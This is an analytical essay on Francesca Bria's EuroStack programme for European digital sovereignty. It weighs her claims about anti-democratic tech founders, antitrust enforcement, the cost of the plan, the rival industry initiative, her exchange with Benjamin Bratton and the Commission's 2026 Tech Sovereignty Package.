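Bria's main evidence for an anti-democratic aim is Thiel, whom she quotes as declaring that "freedom and democracy are no longer compatible". In an April 2009 essay, he actually wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Bria should have quoted him accurately, since her version turns a change of mind into a statement about the world, but the original is about as hostile to democracy as she suggests. The rest of the essay fits her theory less well. Thiel proposed to escape from politics into cyberspace, outer space or floating cities, and he later added that he did not want to take the vote away from anyone.

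Other members of the supposed bloc are harder to classify. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto praises the strength of liberal democracies, but its list of "patron saints" includes Nick Land, the philosopher who named the anti-democratic "Dark Enlightenment". Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, supported Kamala Harris in 2024. Bria lists among the bloc's shared doctrines both the Dark Enlightenment, whose followers want a powerful ruler, and anarcho-capitalism, whose followers want no state. People who hold these views may have common enemies, but that is far from enough to show that they have a common plan.

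Some of them clearly want to live outside democratic control. The journalist Gil Durán makes a case similar to Bria's in his 2026 bestseller *The Nerd Reich*. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* that Durán had earlier written about Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, and about the "network state", the idea that online communities should buy land and win recognition as countries. Projects like these are better evidence of an aim than any quotation, because people have put money into them. But they are small and involve a minority of the industry.

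Bria has also made the much broader claim that every major AI lab depends on opponents of democracy. This is most plausible for xAI, which Musk controls, if his support for the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland makes him an opponent of democracy. Thiel and Musk both backed OpenAI at the start, but it has since relied far more on Microsoft. Thiel's fund joined a large group of investors in Anthropic in February 2026, the same month Anthropic defied the Pentagon. Google DeepMind is funded by Google's advertising revenue and uses Google's own chips. If taking money from Andreessen's firm counts as dependence, the claim also covers Mistral in France, because that firm led one of Mistral's first big funding rounds. Such a broad definition of dependence would do little to distinguish authoritarian technology from the European alternative.

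A better criticism of the labs applies to sincere supporters of democracy as much as to Thiel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that democracies should have the most powerful AI. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that companies that talk like this are still deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent.

### Loud founders and quiet companies

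Cecilia Rikap, an economist at the same University College London institute as Bria, thinks the attention to founders is partly a distraction. In the Green European Journal interview *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), she says that far-right figures such as Musk and Karp matter, but that they "shout very loudly" and draw attention away from the roots of corporate power. She is discussing the debate in general and does not name Bria.

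Rikap traces those roots to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. She distinguishes a chokepoint, which is control of one market, from a "panopticon", a position from which a company can watch a whole network and so plan and organise the work of businesses it does not own. Nvidia has a chokepoint in AI chips. The three cloud companies have several chokepoints as well as the widest view, because other companies sell through their clouds and even Nvidia's chips end up in their data centres. They also do around 90% of their research with thousands of outside organisations, which gives them influence over what universities study.

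The objection applies much more to *The Authoritarian Stack* than to Bria's work as a whole, because the EuroStack report puts the same three companies at the centre of Europe's dependence. Cancelling every Palantir contract in Europe would barely change the hyperscalers' share of the cloud market, but a reader who came to Bria through the later project could easily conclude that Europe's problem is Palantir.

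Founders still matter where one person can decide alone. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, saying he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. No government made that decision, whether or not it was right. Atal and Cohen both trace this personal power partly to corporate law, which lets founders keep shares with extra votes after selling most of the company. Amazon and Microsoft have no such shares, so their leaders are easier to remove, but their replacements would take over the same customers and data centres.

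## Antitrust and public alternatives

Bria wants Europe to weaken the hyperscalers' hold on their customers and to build alternatives those customers could move to.

### Enforcement and champions

The EU's Digital Markets Act already bars the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, from favouring their own services or making it hard for customers to leave. In a talk about the EU's digital laws, Bria asked, "Are we enforcing them? Not really," and added that regulation alone would not be enough. In *Noema*, she also blames competition policy for preventing "the formation of European champions" while American firms grew into monopolies.

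The complaint about enforcement is only partly fair. The Commission fined Google more than €8 billion in three antitrust cases between 2017 and 2019, although a court later annulled one fine, and in April 2025 it fined Apple and Meta under the DMA. But none of these cases was about the cloud, where Bria thinks Europe is most exposed. The Commission did not open DMA investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds until November 2025, two and a half years after the law began to apply.

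Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who worked on several cases against Google, thinks more antitrust enforcement would achieve little. Brussels Signal's *EU tech law struggles to cope with Big Tech behemoths* (2025) quotes her as saying that Europe's cases against Big Tech had "achieved absolutely nothing". In *The 'Sovereignty' Narratives That Don't Help Europe*, Caffarra (2026) questions whether pursuing Google over Search gave Europe a cloud of its own, and argues that customers can't switch to alternatives that nobody has built.

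Bria is right that fines don't get data centres built. But some European cloud providers exist, and the cost of switching keeps customers away from them. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch to a rival. Enforcing that rule would probably help a European provider such as OVH more than fining Google again would.

Bria gives no example of a champion that competition policy blocked. The best-known case is the European Commission's 2019 ban on a merger between the train businesses of Siemens and Alstom. Merger law is hardly the obstacle in cloud computing, because all the European providers could merge and still be far smaller than Amazon. Limits on state subsidies are a more plausible obstacle, but in December 2023 the Commission allowed seven countries to spend up to €1.2 billion on a joint cloud project.

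Strict antitrust is compatible with support for champions as long as the champion is challenging a dominant company. Airbus, which Bria and colleagues cite as a success of industrial policy, gave airlines an alternative to Boeing. The two aims conflict in national markets such as mobile networks, where a merger may produce a stronger company but leaves customers with less choice. They would also conflict if a European cloud company became dominant.

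Bria and colleagues want industrial and competition policy to complement each other. They would attach conditions to public money, such as fair access for other firms and reinvestment of profits. They also want the Commission and the European Investment Bank to take shares in strategically important companies. They don't discuss the conflict of interest this would create for the Commission, which would be enforcing competition law against companies it partly owned.

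### What the EuroStack would buy

Bria (2024), in *The Quest for European Technological Sovereignty*, asked for a €10 billion fund. Four months later, the EuroStack report proposed €10 billion as the first payment into a European Sovereign Tech Fund that would grow to €150 billion over five years and €300 billion over ten. Governments, public banks and private investors would provide the money.

The €300 billion is a fundraising target more than a cost estimate. Bria and colleagues start from a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who thought Europe needed €150 billion of extra digital investment between 2025 and 2030. They extend the period to a decade. In their policy recommendations, they price only three items: €500 million a year for five to seven years to buy European cloud services, €5 billion for quantum technology and €1 billion for shared AI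 platforms. These total less than €10 billion. They don't break down the rest, so it is unclear how much would go to chips and how much to software.

The plans for government purchasing are more concrete. Under a "comply or explain" rule, a public body would have to buy European or justify its choice. By 2030, half of public spending on cloud services would go to EU-based providers. That is ambitious but possible, since governments control this spending. Bria and colleagues also want half of the processors in public administration, defence and critical infrastructure to be European-made by 2030. This is unrealistic because Europe makes few chips, and none that rival Nvidia's best AI processors.

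Public supercomputers would train open AI models for small firms, museums and the media. "Data trusts" would pool data of public interest, with access controls and audits to prevent surveillance. For sensitive records, Bria and colleagues favour federated training, in which a hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, so patients' files stay in the hospital. Public services would use open-source software first, and governments would make it mandatory "where necessary" by 2026.

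An independent body modelled on the European Central Bank would oversee the plan. This is a strange model for a programme of democratic control, because the bank is independent so that elected politicians cannot tell it what to do. The bank also has one main task, keeping prices stable, whereas the new body would have to weigh privacy against cost and one technology against another. Krewer's *EuroStack – A Blueprint for Europe's Digital Future?* (2025), an analysis for the think tank Open Future, asks who would carry out the plan and whether one fund could handle everything from raw materials to public services. Krewer discloses that Open Future gave feedback on the EuroStack report and receives money from its publisher, the Bertelsmann Stiftung.

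### Testing "sovereign" offers

American companies now sell "sovereign" services of their own. In *Noema*, Bria proposes four questions to ask about such a deal:

- Who controls the hardware?
- Which country's security laws apply?
- Can the vendor resist foreign demands for data and foreign export controls?
- Who captures the value?

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg in January 2026, shows how the test works. Amazon runs it through German companies with staff who live in the EU, and says the service could keep operating if it lost contact with the rest of Amazon's network. That is an improvement for customers worried about a sudden cut-off, but Amazon still owns the machines, collects the profits and has to obey American law.

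European projects can also depend on US technology. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, is publicly owned and located in Germany, but it runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The US government couldn't easily stop those chips from working, but it could refuse to let Nvidia sell Europe the next generation. Unlike a rented service, a publicly owned supercomputer therefore gives Europe time to respond to an export ban.

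In her 2026 brief, Bria proposes a Multilateral Compute Access Facility that would give poorer countries subsidised time on public supercomputers for climate modelling, health research and education. A pilot for climate models, possibly based in Bologna, would start with at least five developing countries. She also wants at least ten countries outside the EU to help found a "digital commons coalition" that would share technology. Finally, she proposes an observatory to track the environmental harm done by AI's supply chains.

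The pilot is modest enough to be feasible, though Bria doesn't estimate its cost. Much of the money she identifies for international cooperation comes from EU programmes that end in 2027, and she asks for dedicated funding in the next budget. The pilot has a weakness when judged by her own four questions, because a researcher in Nairobi would use Italian hardware under European law, and Bologna's supercomputer, Leonardo, also runs on Nvidia chips. Bria partly addresses this by calling for cloud and AI infrastructure in at least two partner regions, with partner countries sharing the investment.

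Bria's best precedents come from the countries she hopes to work with. Brazil's central bank built the instant payment system Pix, and India's public payment system handled over $1.5 trillion in 2022. Both are evidence that governments can build digital infrastructure for hundreds of millions of people. But a payment system needs common rules and reliable software far more than advanced chips, so neither precedent makes building a public frontier model look much easier.

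### The price

Even supporters think €300 billion may be too little. Hullin (2026), who directs digital work at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, writes in *Building Europe's technological sovereignty* that the estimate might have been "too conservative". Caffarra, who reviewed the report, calls the figure an understatement and the plan behind it a non-starter.

The highest estimate of what digital sovereignty would cost Europe is €3.6 trillion over ten years. It comes from Nicklas Lundblad, a former Google policy executive, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, whose donors include US technology companies. His *Digital Sovereignty* allows for at least €500 billion to match American cloud and AI, and roughly €200 billion for alternatives to services such as Google Maps and YouTube. Ostertag (2026) publicised the estimate in *Pursuing Digital Sovereignty Could Cost Europe an Estimated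 $4.2T Over 10 Years* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank whose funders include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

These connections are a reason to check the assumptions. The main one is that Europe would replace every American service, which Bria isn't proposing, so most of the €3.6 trillion doesn't apply to her plan. The €500 billion for cloud and AI alone is more relevant, and it is well above her budget for the whole EuroStack. If Lundblad is even roughly right, her budget could fund useful alternatives but not parity with the US.

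*EuroStack's Hypocrisy*, published by ECIPE, puts the gap between EU and US investment in cloud and related technology at $1.36 trillion. ECIPE is a free-trade think tank with core funding from Sweden's Free Enterprise Foundation. Its figure measures how far Europe has fallen behind, so it is less useful for estimating the cost of what Bria wants to build.

Defenders of the plan make poor comparisons too. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank that supported the EuroStack report, argues that the US CHIPS Act deployed €280 billion for a single layer of the Stack. The act's headline figure was $280 billion, but only about $53 billion was direct funding for semiconductors. Most of the rest authorized future spending on science.

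Whatever the right total is, the proposed public funding is much smaller. CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025) notes that the Commission's proposed Competitiveness Fund would spend about €55 billion on digital leadership. CERRE is a think tank whose members include both US technology companies and European telecoms operators. Over a seven-year budget, €55 billion is about €8 billion a year, while the EuroStack needs an average of €30 billion a year.

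Bria and colleagues expect private investors to fill much of the gap. They point to an earlier EU investment fund that turned €35 billion of public money into over €500 billion of investment. The EU's auditors found in 2019 that the fund had overstated its effect in some cases, partly because some projects would have gone ahead without it. Krewer adds that private and public money serve different purposes. A venture capitalist may well back a promising cloud company, but has little reason to pay for maintaining free software that competitors can also use.

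### Two EuroStacks

Bria and Caffarra organised a Brussels conference on digital independence in September 2024 with Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. Caffarra now speaks for the EuroStack Initiative Foundation, a separate industry group that she says has the support of nearly 500 companies. The EuroStack report credits Bria with coining the name in 2023, which is compatible with Caffarra's statement that she first mentioned the concept on the website Tech Policy Press in August 2024.

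Both programmes aim to have European companies supply more of what Europe uses, but they differ on why and how. Caffarra's motive is growth, "not 'democracy' and 'European values.'" She thinks the EU is too slow and divided to run an industrial strategy, so the effort "must be a private initiative or bust". She neither has nor wants a master plan. The initiative's website, EuroStack (2026), nevertheless uses much of Bria's language and attacks people who would leave Europe a "tech vassal and colony".

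Bria writes in *Noema* that more than 200 European businesses back the EuroStack. She probably means the signatories of the industry campaign. They asked for more customers and investment, and signing did not mean endorsing data trusts or a €300 billion fund.

Caffarra's approach has brought European cloud providers some customers. She reports that Airbus has chosen Scaleway, a French provider, and that the Dutch central bank has chosen STACKIT, which belongs to the German retail group Schwarz. But a company that pays for a European cloud considers only its own risk, not how everyone else benefits if a European supplier survives. That is a good economic reason for some public spending, even if Caffarra is right to doubt that Brussels would spend the money well.

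### The argument with Benjamin Bratton

In *Is European AI A Lost Cause?*, Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, objects to Bria's programme on different grounds. He says his 2015 book *The Stack* inspired the EuroStack diagram. In 2025 he joined a panel on the subject that Bria had organised at the Venice Architecture Biennale, and thought he was the only speaker who wanted Europe to build AI. *Noema* published his criticism and her reply.

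Bratton argues that Europe tends to "regulate first, build later (maybe)", which leaves it dependent on the countries that build. Bria again blames weak enforcement and the lack of industrial policy, and asks why the Trump administration would threaten European regulators if their rules did nothing. These threats suggest that the rules burden American companies, but not that European companies benefit from them.

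Her better defence is that Amazon began renting out computing in 2006, twelve years before the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, so recent regulation cannot explain why Europe has no equivalent. Still, Bria and colleagues give Bratton some support in their own report, writing that "complex regulations and excessive red tape" have stifled competition and that the GDPR was harder on small companies than on large ones.

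Bratton also cites unnamed economists who expect EU rules to cut AI investment by 20%. The figure appears to come from a 2021 study by the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF. The study used cost data from CEPS researchers, who objected that it had applied the costs of the most heavily regulated systems far too widely.

Bratton also criticizes a "Critique Industry" of intellectuals, whom he accuses of finding a reason to oppose every actual project. He compares them to the campaigners against nuclear power in Germany, which closed its reactors and was left with more coal and Russian gas. Bria instead blames austerity, limits on state aid and decades without public investment, and points out that American public money paid for the research behind the internet and GPS. She doesn't answer the nuclear comparison. It is weak because German governments closed reactors by law,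 whereas Bratton names no European cloud or AI project that critics stopped.

However, he has a point about the panel, since one speaker, the architect Marina Otero Verzier, described helping to mobilise resistance to data centres in Chile. Bria replies that understanding AI's environmental and social harms is a "prerequisite" for building it well. That is reasonable, but she doesn't say which data centres she would approve over local objections, and anyone running a programme of this size would have to make that decision repeatedly.

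Bria does not answer Bratton's technical objection that her diagram adds AI as a "final tacked-on layer" to a design Europe should have built fifteen years ago. The EuroStack report is less old-fashioned than he suggests, since it calls AI the "cornerstone" and plans chips, cloud and AI together. His objection fits Caffarra better, because she describes AI as merely "a use case" of cloud, software and data. The objection still matters for spending, because a data centre of ordinary servers can store a ministry's files and yet be nearly useless for training a frontier model.

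They also disagree about diffusion, the spread of AI use through the economy. Bratton wants Europe to concentrate on diffusion because he expects using models to create more value than making them. Bria answers that whoever controls the infrastructure decides what AI exists and which interests it serves. She describes his position as "Europe as consumer, not builder". This is inaccurate, because he recommends diffusion "rather than solely new infrastructure" and says he would love to see Europe build its own technology. Her report also proposes policies for diffusion, namely AI vouchers for small firms and a network of advice centres.

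Bria doesn't explain what a European firm should use during the ten years of building. Waiting would be expensive, and buying American services now could deepen the dependence. Hullin suggests a sensible compromise in which public contracts would require open interfaces, portable data and a "right to exit".

Bratton's slogan for the worst kind of European sovereignty, "Blood and Soil and Data!", is unfair to Bria, who explicitly rejects self-sufficiency. His better point is that open-source software such as Linux, which he calls "anti-sovereign", succeeded because anyone anywhere can use it for any purpose. Bria doesn't respond, but she could have accepted his description of Linux and rejected his conclusion, because a government that can run and change its own copy is safe from a cut-off even if everyone else has a copy too.

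Bria is asking for one of the largest construction programmes in the EU's history, and she disagrees with Bratton mostly about who should own the results. *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, by *Noema*'s editor, Gardels, instead presents their exchange as American speed against European caution.

### The Commission's package

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order on Fable 5, the European Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package. It contains a second Chips Act, an open-source strategy and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years.

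Much of this resembles the EuroStack, but there is no good evidence that Bria's work produced it. In 2024, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised a cloud and AI act, and the EuroStack report lists the act among existing EU policies. Bria may have had some influence as an adviser, but so did many others.

The act is still a proposal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers.

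The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels of assurance for cloud services and rules for how public bodies assess risk and buy these services. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, objects on behalf of CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), written with a University of Amsterdam law professor, reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that the act is more likely to "preserve the status quo". One reason is that the act treats dependence as a problem of information security, even though a service can keep data very safe and still be almost impossible to leave.

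The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, argues in Project Syndicate's *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty* that the package does too little about market concentration. Much of the value from new data centres could flow to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already dominate Europe's cloud market. They and other large technology companies can also buy promising rivals, as they did with nearly 100 AI start-ups between 2010 and 2023.

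This is a strong objection to a policy that only adds capacity, and Bria's programme deals with it better than the Commission's. Public shareholdings could stop a foreign takeover even where competition law could not. But many investors back start-ups because they hope to sell them to a company like Google. If Europe blocks such sales, some of that money will go elsewhere, and Bria's fund would have to replace it.
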